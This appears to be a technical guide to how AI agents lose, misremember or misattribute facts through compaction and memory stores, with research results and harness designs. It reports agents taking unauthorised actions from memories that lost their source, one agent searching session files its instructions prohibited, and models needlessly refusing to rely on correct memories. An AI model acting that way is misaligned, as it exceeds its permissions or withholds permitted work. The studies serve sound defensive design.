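| Tool | Does a rerun test the old result? |
|---|---|
| Count the lines in a file whose checksum hasn't changed | Yes |
| List the columns of billing_ledger | Only if nobody has changed the table since |
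| Count the rows in billing_ledger | No, if other programs add or delete rows |
| Repeat the load test | Only roughly, because the results vary |
| Run the migration script again | No, because it changes the data |

The load test returned 7 failures in 50,000 requests. Suppose the true failure rate is exactly that, nothing has changed, and requests fail independently. A rerun would return exactly 7 failures only about 15% of the time, and anything from 2 to 13 would be unremarkable. If a rerun returned 4, the agent couldn't conclude that its memory of 7 was wrong, because it can confirm the original count only from r0082.

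Repeating the test is also a poor way to decide whether the release meets the limit of 5 failures. Under the same assumptions, a rerun would produce 5 or fewer failures about 30% of the time. An agent that ran the test three more times would have about a 66% chance of getting at least one result within the limit, even though the system had not improved.

To see whether performance has changed, the agent can compare the two counts:

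z = (b − a) ÷ √(a + b)

Here a and b are the numbers of failures in two tests of the same size. Chance alone would rarely give a value above about 2 or below about −2. A second test with 12 failures gives 1.1, which is weak evidence of a change, while one with 20 gives 2.5. Real failures often come in bursts, so the normal variation may be larger than this formula assumes. The agent should also use r0081 to confirm that both tests used the same server and settings.

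A rerun can also do harm. If each test request creates an invoice, repeating the test could add 50,000 more rows to billing_ledger, possibly before 18:00. When a tool has side effects, the agent should check for the effect instead of repeating the action. If the agent must retry an action that may already have succeeded, Jarmak recommends reusing the identifier it saved before the first attempt. The receiving service can then recognise the repeat and return the earlier result.

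Some live tools return old or incomplete information. Claude Code's WebFetch tool stores each response for 15 minutes by default, so checking a status page again after ten minutes may return the old version. For most pages, the agent also receives an answer written by a smaller model instead of the page itself. Anthropic warns that a detail may be missing from the answer because the agent didn't ask for it in the prompt, and suggests fetching the unprocessed page with `curl`.

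### What outdated memories do to an agent's answers

#### Old and new facts in the same search results

An archive that keeps every version of a fact can return the wrong one. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured this using 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete played for. For the 468 facts reserved for testing, an outdated version ranked first 53.0% of the time in a search by meaning and 59.2% in a keyword search.

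In the search by meaning, sorting the two best matches by date raised the share of correct first results from 46.4% to 92.5%. But for 97.4% of questions, the top five results still included both a current and an outdated version, which affected the answers. Murshed compared two methods that always ranked the same statement first and differed only in the remaining results. When the results showed no dates, the two methods' accuracy differed by 29.5 points for one model and 65.6 for another.

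A harness should therefore date every result and leave replaced facts out of ordinary searches. To leave them out, it has to recognise when two records concern the same fact, which is harder when the wording varies. One method overwrote old facts by matching full names. Its first result was correct 97.2% of the time, but only 16.9% when later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". A harness could similarly fail to match "billing_ledger" with "the billing table".

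#### STALE

Facts often go out of date without any message mentioning it. If the migration agent adds an index to the database at turn 70, the load test results from turn 41 no longer describe the system.

In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice such changes. They wrote 400 scenarios about everyday life and placed each in a chat history of up to 150,000 tokens. In some, a later message concerned the same fact as an earlier one, as when a user who lived in Seattle mentioned setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In others, a change in one fact indirectly affected another, as when a user who cycled to work broke a leg.

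Each scenario had three questions. The first asked directly whether the old fact was still true. The second assumed it was, for example by requesting a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. The third was an ordinary request, such as for a commuting plan, that the model could answer well only by taking the change into account. Another model marked the answers, and its marks matched human judgments 95.8% of the time.

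The table averages the results for direct and indirect changes. LightMem and CUPMem are memory systems, and both ran on GPT-4o-mini.

| System | Direct question | False assumption | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
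| LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Models often accepted a false assumption even when they could identify the change if asked directly. In the migration, a user might ask, "Since p95 is 483 ms, can we release?" A model might accept the figure without mentioning that the database had changed since the test.

Better search would have fixed only some of these failures. LightMem retrieved the new information for 77.5% of the questions with a false assumption, but 99.0% of those answers were still wrong. When new information arrived, LightMem's search found the matching old memory 60.5% of the time, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those memories for updating.

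*When Does Memory Help?* found a similar gap in agents that use tools. In 55 difficult episodes, the memory system supplied the correct latest value, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them.

When new information arrives, CUPMem, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, searches for old memories that the change might affect and keeps, replaces or retires each one. This greatly improved answers to questions with false assumptions, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on ordinary requests. The models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better. The scenarios gave models no files or live tools to check, so the scores measure how well models infer a change from conversation alone.

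#### When old memories are worse than none

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when facts reverse. An agent had to choose the right tool for each of 160 tasks, divided into four phases. The correct choices were stable in the first phase, changed slightly in the second, reversed completely in the third, and returned to the original ones in the fourth. The researchers ran this 50 times with simulated tasks and 50 times with programs that read real files. The table shows success rates during the reversal.

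| Memory | Simulated tasks | Real files |
|---|---|---|
| Add every memory and keep it active | 0.210 | 0.203 |
| Replace a memory when a new method succeeds | 0.210 | 0.203 |
| No memory | 0.309 | 0.298 |
| Clear the memory after a failure | 0.796 | 0.771 |
| TEPA | 0.950 | 0.950 |

TEPA files each memory under a key for its subject. When enough new evidence contradicts a memory, TEPA removes it from ordinary searches but keeps it for later inspection. Most of TEPA's errors came just after the reversal, before it had enough evidence. Replacing old memories didn't help here because the system saved only successful methods, so the old memory stayed active until a new method worked.

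Zhou and colleagues express the harm as a minimum increase in the error rate:

extra errors ≥ q × η

Here q is the probability that a search returns the outdated memory along with the current one, and η is the probability that the agent then follows the outdated one. With q at 0.97, which is close to Murshed's figure for the top five results, and an invented value of 0.2 for η, the increase is at least 19 percentage points.

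A fixed program chose the tools in the reversal experiment, so the results don't show how often a language model, which might have disregarded an old memory, would make this mistake. In a separate test, DeepSeek-v4-Flash answered questions about facts that had changed. It scored 0.583 when every memory stayed active and 0.890 with TEPA. Simply replacing each fact with its latest version also scored 0.890, so TEPA's extra mechanisms didn't improve the score in that test. In a version with a very long history, TEPA scored 0.000, compared with 0.350 for keeping every memory active.

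Deleting old information also causes problems. *AMBER* (2026) compared web agents that kept adding to their memory with agents that overwrote it. Only 25.6% of the overwritten memories still contained an error message at the second step, and 0.8% did at the fifth. Agents that overwrote their memory repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for agents that kept adding to it. TEPA avoids this loss by retiring old memories instead of deleting them, provided the agent can still search the retired ones.

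### Checking a memory before using it

GitHub (2026) describes a memory system in which its Copilot agents check stored facts against the current code. An agent stores each fact with citations to the lines that support it. GitHub prompts other agents to read those lines in the current branch before using the fact, and to store a corrected version if the lines contradict it.

To test this, GitHub added false memories with irrelevant or nonexistent citations. It reports that agents consistently found and corrected them, but doesn't say how many trials it ran. In a separate comparison, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests with memory and 83% without. This shows a benefit from the whole system, but not how much the checks contributed.

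The checks work best for facts that an agent can confirm by reading the code. One of GitHub's example memories is a rule that the version number must match in three files. Reading the files can show that the numbers match now, but not that they must. Personal preferences are even harder to check, and GitHub says in its documentation that Copilot uses its "best judgment" to decide whether a preference still applies.

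### When the summary, the archive and the file disagree

Suppose it is 16:40 UTC on the day of the migration, and the agent finds three start times for writes to billing_ledger. Its summary gives 19:00, the user's message in r0005 gives 18:00, and the settings file that controls the migration program gives 17:00. The agent can resolve the conflict in six steps:

1. It decides what it needs to know. "When may I write?" is a question about the user's permission, while "When will the program start?" is about the current settings.
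2. It opens the original message. This contains 18:00, so the summary is wrong unless the user changed the time later.
3. It searches later user messages for a change. If the user had written "you can write from 17:00", the newer message would apply. In this case, there is no such message.
4. It reads the settings file again, without using a cached copy, and saves the result in the archive with the time and a checksum.
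5. It finds out who changed the file. The version history shows that a colleague set the time to 17:00 that afternoon. The colleague may have had permission, but the file doesn't prove it.
6. It keeps the program from starting and asks the user. After the reply, it adds a dated correction with pointers to the user's messages and the file, and marks the line in the summary as replaced.

The file correctly shows that the program would start at 17:00, and the archive correctly shows that the user allowed writes only from 18:00. If the agent had relied on the file for both the start time and the user's permission, it would have broken the user's rule.

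Other combinations have different likely causes.

| What the agent finds | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The archive and file agree, but the summary differs | Compaction changed the detail. | Later messages, before correcting the summary |
| The summary and archive agree, but the file differs | Someone changed the file, or the agent never made a planned change. | The version history and the log of file writes |
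| The summary and file agree, but the archived message differs | The user changed the instruction later, or the agent wrote the file from a faulty summary. | Later messages, and who wrote the file |

The last combination is the easiest to misjudge, because two sources seem to outweigh one. If the agent copied the file from the summary, the file and the summary count as a single source.

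## Noticing that a memory needs checking, and acting on it

An agent checks a memory only if something prompts it to, but a summary that has lost a detail usually reads as if it were complete. At turn 162, the migration agent's summary contains "The billing tables are scheduled for the evening." Nothing in this sentence shows that it began as a ban. *KVMem* (2026) explains that if two different histories produce the same summary, a model that sees only the summary can't tell which of them happened.

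A summary may even include a false statement that it is complete. *Delivery, Not Storage* (Saha, 2026) describes a pilot test in which an agent had to remember ten facts. According to the first summary, the agent had kept all ten, but the summary contained none of them.

Psychologists call the ability to judge one's own memory metamemory. In 1990, Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens divided it into monitoring (judging the state of a memory) and control (acting on that judgment). An agent can fail at either. It may not notice that "almost no failures" is too vague to compare with a limit of 5, or it may notice and approve the release anyway. The models in the STALE tests often recognised that a fact was outdated when asked about it directly, but accepted it when it was the premise of a question. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a 2026 survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues, reports that models often fail to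 change their behaviour even when they have information that predicts a failure.

Compaction makes monitoring harder when it rewrites a guess as a conclusion. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. Partway through each task, a summarising model compressed the agent's history to about a tenth of its length, and the agent then continued. It finished 56.7% of the tasks on average across twelve summarising models, and 68.5% with the best of them, Claude Opus 5.

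Chen and colleagues then compared the summaries from failed runs with the original histories. Among runs that ended early, 56.7% had a summary that presented something unresolved as settled, compared with 46.0% of runs that used up their allowed actions. When a summary had left out something critical, the agent was 18.2 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work. These are associations within failed runs, so they don't prove what caused each failure. But they suggest that a harness could watch for repeated work as a sign of a lost memory, though this wouldn't catch an agent that stops early because it trusts a false conclusion.

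An agent that stores a firm conclusion is also less likely to gather evidence that could correct it. *Belief Memory* (2026) gives the example of an agent that stores "API X failed" and then avoids the API, so it never finds out that the API works again.

### Warning signals

| Signal | What it suggests | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance label | who made a statement, and whether the memory quotes or paraphrases it | A model may have written the wrong label. |
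| Age | that the facts may have changed since | A file can change within a minute, while a record of what a user wrote stays accurate. |
| Number of rewrites | how many chances a detail has had to change | One bad rewrite can do more damage than ten careful ones. |
| A marker such as "details omitted, see r0082" | that a fuller version exists | Details the summariser overlooked have no marker. |
| Disagreement between sources | that at least one is wrong, outdated or about something else | Copies of the same mistake agree. |
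| Repeated work | that the agent has lost an earlier result | The agent may be repeating a step deliberately, to check it. |
| The model's confidence | how sure the model is of its answer | The model may be sure of a wrong detail. |

The harness can produce most of these signals without asking a model. It knows when it recorded each message and how often a model has rewritten the material since. It can also compare a memory with the linked original, and label the memory as quoted only if the text matches exactly. A label for the user's instruction could look like this:

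```
CLAIM: Do not write to billing_ledger before 18:00 UTC
SOURCE: user message, turn 3, r0005
FORM: quoted
RECORDED: 7 October 2026
REWRITES: 0
```

An agent should count a passage's rewrites from the original, because a summary written a minute ago may contain a sentence that models have already reworded three times.

A summariser can write "details omitted" only for omissions it detects. To cover the others, the harness can add "Exact wording and figures may be missing" to the line that lists the records a summary covers. The harness can also check whether a memory is in the form the next step requires. A scheduled command needs a time and a time zone, so a memory that gives only "evening" is a reason to open the original, however reliable the summary seems.

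### When a memory loses the limits attached to its source

The source of a statement determines what an agent may do with it, as well as how likely it is to be true. Suppose an agent reads in a manual page from the migration archive that writes to billing tables are safe during maintenance. This advice may be correct, but it doesn't give the agent permission to write to billing_ledger. If a summary keeps the advice but drops its source, the agent could mistake the advice for the user's approval.

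A memory can record a claim without recording who made it, which Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) call authority collapse in *When Memory Becomes Authority*. In their example, a user's own statement and another person's report are both stored as "The user lives in Seattle." Only the user's statement would justify changing the address in the user's profile, but an agent reading the memory can't tell which one it came from.

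The test used 350 pairs of histories. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim and led to the same later task, but the user made the claim in one, while in the other it came from a tool, a third party or the assistant, and the user never adopted it. Seven models wrote memories from these histories, each using seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from existing memory systems.

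Authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations. In the other one, the model stored none of the unauthorised claims, so it could not misrepresent their source. On average, the models omitted 74.0% of the unauthorised claims, stored 17.8% without the limits on their use, and stored 8.2% with those limits. More than two thirds of the unauthorised claims they stored therefore lacked the limits.

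When the prompt identified the claim and required the model to keep it, the share stored without limits rose to 55.8%. Also asking the model to preserve the speaker, any uncertainty and any approval by the user reduced the share to 9.9%.

#### What makes an agent respect the limits

In a second experiment, Zhan and colleagues gave agents a task and a prepared memory, and varied how much information the memory gave about its source. The table shows the results averaged across seven models.

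| What the agent received | Unauthorised actions | Authorised tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim and a general warning that memories may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim with its source described in the text | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim and a separate authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Both the described source and the label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

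When given only the claim, agents acted about equally often whether or not the user had authorised the action. The general warning made them act less often in both cases, so it didn't help them tell the two apart. The label helped them do so because it specified whether the memory could justify an action. Smaller models may still ignore the label. GPT-5.4 mini took 33.1% of the unauthorised actions with the label, and 13.4% when the text also described the source.

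Zhan and colleagues also tested the whole process, from writing memories to acting on them. A model traced each memory to the message that supported it, and ordinary code then labelled the memory by whether the user, the assistant or a tool had written that message. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 out of 350 to none, while the share of authorised tasks completed stayed at about 40%. That share stayed low partly because the memories contained only 256 of the 350 authorised claims, and labelling memories doesn't recover the missing claims.

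In these tests, no tool output could authorise an action. A real system might need exceptions, such as a ticketing tool that records a manager's approval.

### Why an "unverified" label is not enough

A label that casts doubt on a memory doesn't show the agent how to settle the doubt. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested this with an agent that decides who may access a system. Its memory listed one user with a higher clearance than she had. Some tests labeled the memory as recorded earlier and not reconciled. Kwon also tried the label on correct memories and counted how often the agent needlessly referred a request to a person.

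| Model | Wrong approvals, no label | Wrong approvals, "unverified" label | Needless referrals, correct memory with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 18% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 33% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 71% | 19% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 77% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 77% | 0% |

The first column is identical because it reflects the mix of requests in the test. Two models ignored the label when the memory was wrong, and the two Claude models often refused to rely on the memory even when it was right. A stronger instruction not to trust the memory prevented every wrong approval, but the agents then referred every request to a person, even when the memory was correct.

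Kwon then gave three of the models a directory with the true clearance, and they made no wrong approvals or needless referrals. The directory was always right in this test, but a real one might not be. Even so, the result suggests that a warning should come with a way to check the memory, such as a pointer to the original.

The danger exists even without an attacker. In another test, someone mentioned early in a conversation that a colleague was an administrator, and she later lost that role in a session that was never given to the memory system. The memory products Mem0 and LangMem both stored her administrator role as a plain fact. An agent approved 69% of her requests when using Mem0's memories and 75% when using LangMem's, although she wasn't entitled to any of the ones it should have questioned.

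#### Keeping labels through compression

A summariser may also drop the label. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, compared recording the source and certainty of 60 claims in brackets after each claim with recording them in separate fields marked "SOURCE" and "CERTAINTY". A model then compressed each note along with several others. The same model, shown only the compressed text and the claim, judged whether the text still presented that claim as qualified.

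| Summarising model | In brackets | In labelled fields |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.4% | 30.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.8% | 56.1% |

Kwon published a prediction, then repeated the Haiku test with 60 new claims and found almost the same difference, 15.6 percentage points. Making the bracketed text longer didn't help. Writing the source and certainty as full sentences worked about as well as putting them in fields, but a program can check fields more easily, for example by rejecting a record that has no source when the original message includes one.

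Labelled fields did worst when sources disagreed, because one "SOURCE" field had to hold two conflicting attributions. If a settings file and a user's message give different start times, the harness should store a separate record for each.

These tests compressed eight notes into 25 words or fewer, so ordinary compaction would probably preserve more. But even the labelled fields were often lost. A harness can avoid the problem by storing labels outside the text that the model compresses and reattaching them afterwards, as it does with pinned rules.

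### The model's own confidence

An agent could ask itself how sure it is of a memory. Most research on how well this works concerns facts a model learned in training, so it is weak evidence of whether a model can judge a summary.

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, gave models trivia questions and asked them separately whether they knew each answer. They measured how well the models distinguished the two cases with a score called d′:

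d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of correctly answered questions for which the model claimed to know the answer. The false-alarm rate is the share of incorrectly answered questions for which it made the same claim. Φ⁻¹ converts each rate into a position on a standard bell curve, and the score is the hit rate's position minus the false-alarm rate's. A score of 0 means the model's claims don't distinguish questions it gets right from those it gets wrong, about 1 is moderate, and 2.5 or more is close to perfect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a hit rate of 84.4% and a false-alarm rate of 52.5%, which gives 1.01 − 0.06 = 0.95.

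The last two columns of this table follow from the percentages in the paper.

| Model | d′ | Questions answered correctly | Wrong answers it doubted | Correct answers it doubted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 0.94 | 85% | 23% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.68 | 93% | 12% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.95 | 93% | 48% | 16% |

An agent that checked only the answers it doubted would miss about half of Claude's errors and almost nine tenths of Gemini's. Newer versions of all three models may do better. Training can also improve the skill, and Park and colleagues used it to raise the score of a small open model, Qwen2.5 3B, from 0.29 to 1.02.

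A model's confidence is likely to be even less useful for judging whether a summary is accurate. When a model answers a trivia question, a weak memory from training may lower its confidence. But if compaction has changed a load test result from "483 ms" to "438 ms", the model can read the wrong figure as clearly as the right one, so its confidence about what the summary contains is no evidence of what the test measured.

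There is little direct research on metamemory in language models. Liu and colleagues describe studies in which GPT models mostly failed to predict what they would later remember, but it is unclear whether this applies to newer models. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) also found few methods for handling uncertain memories. It warns that an agent that stores a guess without its confidence in that guess may later present it as fact. The best time to record doubt is therefore while the model still has the original evidence in context.

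A model's reported confidence may also reflect how committed it is to its answer more than whether the answer is correct, according to research cited in *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026). *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) found that measurements of a model's internal activity predicted success much better than the text it wrote, but that study concerned task completion, not memory for details. Builders who use a model through a company's API usually can't measure its internal activity.

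### What an agent can know before it searches

What a memory system records can matter more than which model reads it. In *Knowing the Store*, Mullick and Tüzün (2026) tested whether models could tell, before retrieving anything, that a store contained a record they must not rely on. In their example, a user plans a Saturday hike and then cancels it. An agent that retrieves only the plan will give the wrong answer.

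#### The test

Mullick and Tüzün asked 148 questions, each about three versions of a store:

- one with a valid record that answered the question
- one where that record had been replaced, cancelled or had expired
- one with no such record

Each question was worded the same way in all three versions, so the wording couldn't give away the answer. The models saw a short description of the store, without any of the stored values. It gave the number of records with each status and listed attribute names, such as `hiking_preference`. It listed the names of replaced records, but gave only counts for cancelled and expired ones.

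The main score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen store with an unusable record as more suspicious than a store without one. Guessing scores 0.50. For comparison, Mullick and Tüzün used a simple lookup, in which a small program for comparing meanings measures how closely the question matches the listed names. The lookup doesn't use a language model to write or reason about an answer.

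| Reader | Only replaced records named | Cancelled and expired records named too |
|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.84 | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.85 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

#### When a better model helped

The three stronger models beat the lookup overall because they noticed when the number of cancelled or expired records changed. They had no reliable advantage where the description named the affected records. On questions about replaced records, the lookup scored 0.92 and the three models 0.93 to 0.94. The lists in this test were short, averaging 2.6 names.

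Some models had an advantage over the lookup on longer lists. When Mullick and Tüzün padded the lists to 60 names, the lookup fell to 0.74. Luna and Sol lost only 0.06 to 0.07, while the other three models fell as far as the lookup, or nearly as far. In a stricter comparison that removed the clues given by list length, only Sol kept a reliable lead on both of the paper's measures.

Models also differed in how well they identified when an old record was still relevant. For example, a start time that has since been replaced is the wrong answer to "When may I write?" but is needed to answer "How did the start time change?" When the instructions explained this distinction, the three stronger models scored 0.88 to 0.99, while GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.48 and 0.55.

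#### When the store's own records were wrong

The descriptions in the tests above came from accurate reference data. Mullick and Tüzün also tested metadata recorded by FR-Bank, a memory system from their earlier work, on a larger set of 661 questions.

| Reader | Accurate description | FR-Bank's own metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.71 |

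FR-Bank marked 5,968 of its 18,936 entries as outdated, but the reference data contained only about 102 outdated entries. In 72% of the cases where a change should have replaced an old statement, it still listed the old statement as active. These false warnings and missed changes made its descriptions of little use to the models.

Mullick and Tüzün conclude that the store's records limited every reader they tested. If a system never records a cancellation, a better model can't find it in the description. For the migration agent, a useful description might contain "User instructions: 6 active, 1 replaced. Replaced: billing_ledger start time." The count alone would show that an instruction had changed, but not which one.

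The study tested only monitoring, not whether better judgments would lead agents to give better answers. All of its memory stores came from 40 invented people.

In its one result about retrieval, an ordinary search found 54 of the 104 records that should have changed the answer. When ordinary code also fetched outdated records whose names matched the question, the total rose to 85, and the added text averaged less than half a line per question. Having a model decide when to fetch them produced the same total. A search that kept only the newest record for each attribute found none of the 26 cancellations. A harness can therefore fetch replaced and cancelled records automatically, without relying on the model to check for them.

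### Supplying a memory when the agent needs it

Saha takes this idea further by having the harness insert memories when they become relevant. In one test, an agent had to add a feature to a large program. Its memory store already contained four relevant notes, and it had working search tools and instructions to use them, but it made no memory calls in 114 turns. In tests by Salle and colleagues, giving agents a file with their earlier context did not raise scores.

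Saha's system attaches a trigger to each note. A trigger can be a file path, a function name, a topic, an event such as the end of a compaction, or a time. Ordinary code checks the triggers, so the model doesn't have to remember that the note exists. In two test runs, the harness inserted a warning about a particular file when the agent first opened it, then suppressed repeats until the next compaction.

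Each inserted note is labeled as an AI session's record that the agent should verify. If the file has changed since the note was written, the harness adds a second warning. In the migration, any command that mentions billing_ledger could trigger the insertion of the user's original message from turn 3.

#### The repeated-compaction test

Saha gave Claude Haiku 4.5 ten invented facts, such as a rollback deadline, then deleted the file that contained them. The agent spent the rest of the session auditing 64 source files, which forced more than a hundred compactions, and then had to include the ten facts in its final report. The agent had no memory store in one run, while in the other the harness inserted the facts after each compaction.

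| | No memory store | Facts inserted by the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Compactions | 108 | 138 |
| Summaries with all ten facts | 2 | 53 |
| Summaries with none of them | 106 | 85 |
| Facts in the final report | 10, taken from session files | 10 |
| Cost | $21.26 | $28.94 |

Each summary contained either all of the facts or none of them. The model left them out of its first three summaries and its last 72, even though they were in view. The omissions didn't matter in the second run, because the harness reinserted the facts after every compaction, using about 240 tokens each time.

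The agent without a store also reported all ten facts, but only by searching the harness's saved session files, which its instructions prohibited. It searched them only when the final prompt asked for the facts, so it would have been working without them for most of the audit.

The second agent kept the ten facts but lost track of its task. It skipped two parts of the audit and began referring to "Phase 52", although the audit had only sixteen phases. Later summaries repeated the mistake. The harness could not correct it because nobody had stored the plan. A builder should therefore store the task description and the list of completed steps along with facts and rules.

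Saha ran each version of this test only once, with a small model and his own software, Vectr. The audit in the second run was also less complete, at 70% compared with 93%, but that agent had to read files in smaller pieces. The test shows that the harness can reliably deliver a stored fact, but not that the fact is still true or that an agent will act on it correctly.

### When a check is worth its cost

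Checking every memory would use up the space and time that compaction saves. A check is worthwhile when p × r × L > c, where p is the chance that the memory is wrong, r is the chance that the check would correct it, L is the loss if the agent acts on the error, and c is the space and time the check uses, measured in the same units as L.

Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. With one, it is p × (1 − r) × L, plus the cost c. The agent should check when this total is lower, which simplifies to:

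p × r × L > c

Suppose the user asks in passing how the load test went. The agent has a note that p95 was 483 ms, with a 10% chance that the figure is wrong. Opening the original would correct the error 95% of the time, and the confusion from a slightly wrong answer would cost the user about 5 cents. The expected benefit of checking is 0.10 × 0.95 × $0.05, or about half a cent. If the extra request costs 2 cents, the agent should answer from its note and say the figure is approximate.

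Now suppose the agent is about to write to billing_ledger. This time it estimates only a 5% chance that its memory of the start time is wrong, but an early write would cost $1,000 to repair. The benefit of checking is 0.05 × 0.95 × $1,000, or $47.50, so the agent should open r0005 first.

The same formula gives the lowest chance of error that justifies a 2-cent check. All of the losses are invented.

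| Use of the memory | Loss if wrong | Check if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioning p95 in conversation | $0.05 | 42% |
| Putting the error code in a bug report | $20 | 0.1% |
| Writing to billing_ledger | $1,000 | 0.002% |

An agent that was 99.9% sure of the start time should still check it before writing. So the harness can require a check before any action where a mistake would be serious, without precisely measuring the model's confidence.

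The value of r depends on where the agent looks. If it copied a wrong time from its summary into plan.md, rereading plan.md will almost certainly not correct the error. Opening r0005 can correct the wording, but it won't show whether the user changed the time later. If there is still a 0.5% chance of such a change, and searching later messages would find it 90% of the time, the search is worth $4.50, so the agent should search them too.

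Asking the user might cost $5 of their time. If the two lookups leave only a 0.1% chance of error, asking would save about 95 cents on average, so it isn't worth $5. If the archive is unavailable, the original 5% chance of error remains, and the agent should ask.

An agent can't apply this rule to a ban that its summary has lost, so the harness should base the check on the action the agent is about to take. Before any write to a table, the harness can search the archive for user messages that mention the table and show them to the agent.

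### How to report a recollection

Even after checking a memory, an agent can mislead the user by making a paraphrase sound like a quotation. The agent's wording should show how it knows what it reports.

| What the agent has | What it can tell the user |
|---|---|
| The original, which it has just read | The load test returned "7 of 50,000 requests failed" (r0082). |
| A note that p95 was 483 ms | From my notes, p95 was about 480 ms. I haven't checked the original result. |
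| A summary that p95 was under 500 ms | My summary has p95 under 500 ms, but not the exact figure. |
| A note of an error code | My notes give the code as E4127. I haven't checked it. |
| No original after a search | I couldn't find the original error message, so I can't quote it. |

An agent should put quotation marks only around text it has just read in the original, because an earlier compaction may have changed a quotation in its summary. The harness can enforce this by comparing each quoted passage in a reply with the records the agent has opened since the last compaction. If it finds no match, it can prompt the agent to open the source or remove the quotation marks.

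An agent can use "about" for a measurement it remembers, but it shouldn't invent precision by turning "under 500 ms" into "about 490 ms". "About" doesn't suit error codes, which have no approximate value, or strict limits, since "about 18:00" would make the limit a loose one. The agent should look up such details or say that it hasn't checked them.

Another agent may later store the report as a memory, so any doubt it expresses needs to be hard to miss. In *Manufactured Confidence*, most models treated a claim with "reportedly" as plain fact. When the claim was described as recorded but never verified, wrong approvals fell to 1% or less for all five models. A separate "unverified" label had a similar meaning but worked much less well, so builders should test the exact wording they plan to use.

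A search that finds something related can also lead a model to answer when it should report that the detail is missing. One study found that models made this mistake more often with original passages than with extracted facts. If the user asks about shard 7 and the agent finds a lock timeout on shard 3, it can mention that result, but it should also state that it found no message for shard 7.

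## Testing whether an agent's recollections are exact

An agent can quote a memory and cite its record number but still get the figure wrong. To measure how often this happens, a builder can choose exact details from a session, make the harness compact the history, and then ask the agent for those details in questions called probes.

### A test procedure

1. Take a long session of the kind of work the agent will do, and pick exact details from it. Plant more if a kind is missing. The set should include instructions, prohibitions, identifiers, measurements, error messages, dates and reasons for decisions, spread over the start, middle and end.
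2. Write a probe for each detail, with the correct answer and the number of the record that contains it. Add probes about details that never appeared.
3. Ask every probe while the full history is still in the context window, then ask a model that has seen none of it. If the agent fails with the full history, compaction isn't the cause. If a model without the history succeeds, the answer is too easy to guess.
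4. Force one compaction, then ask each probe in its own copy of the session.
5. Let the original session continue, and repeat step 4 after the third, tenth and thirtieth compactions.
6. Score the answer, the source the agent cites, and whether it opened that source.

Planted values should differ from common defaults, and planted rules should read like ordinary messages. The workspace shouldn't contain the answers unless the builder wants to test whether the agent finds them there.

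Each probe needs its own copy of the session because asking a question changes the history. If the tester asks about the load test in the main session, the answer may enter the next summary and survive only because the tester asked.

A builder should also repeat each compaction, because summaries of the same history vary. Cim and colleagues had four open models summarise the same input ten times. The standard deviation of summary length was 20% to 34% of the average for inputs of 4,000 tokens, and 43% to 172% for inputs of 96,000 tokens. Lowering the limit at which the harness compacts triggers compaction sooner, but each summary then covers less text, so some runs should use the normal limit.

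These invented probes would suit the migration agent:

| Probe | Correct answer | Record |
|---|---|---|
| When may you start writing to billing_ledger? | 18:00 UTC on 7 October | r0005 |
| How many requests failed in the load test? | 7 of 50,000 | r0082 |
| What was the exact error on shard 7? | "E4127 lock timeout on shard 7" | r0116 |
| What was the load test's p99? | The test didn't report one. | r0082 |
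| Why did the user ban writes before 20:00 UTC? | The user's limit was 18:00 UTC. | r0005 |

The last two questions test whether the agent invents details. The fourth asks for a figure that never existed, and the fifth contains a false assumption. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for memory systems, has 3,467 questions, including 828 about unmentioned details and 769 with false assumptions. A builder should report these results separately, because an agent that answers "I don't know" to everything would pass every question about a missing detail.

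The harness's log, not the agent's own account, should determine whether the agent looked something up.

| Answer | What the log shows | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The agent opened the right record. | The answer rests on the original. |
| Correct, with a citation | The agent never opened the cited record. | It copied the pointer from its summary and didn't check it. |
| Wrong | The agent opened the right record. | It misread or ignored the text. |
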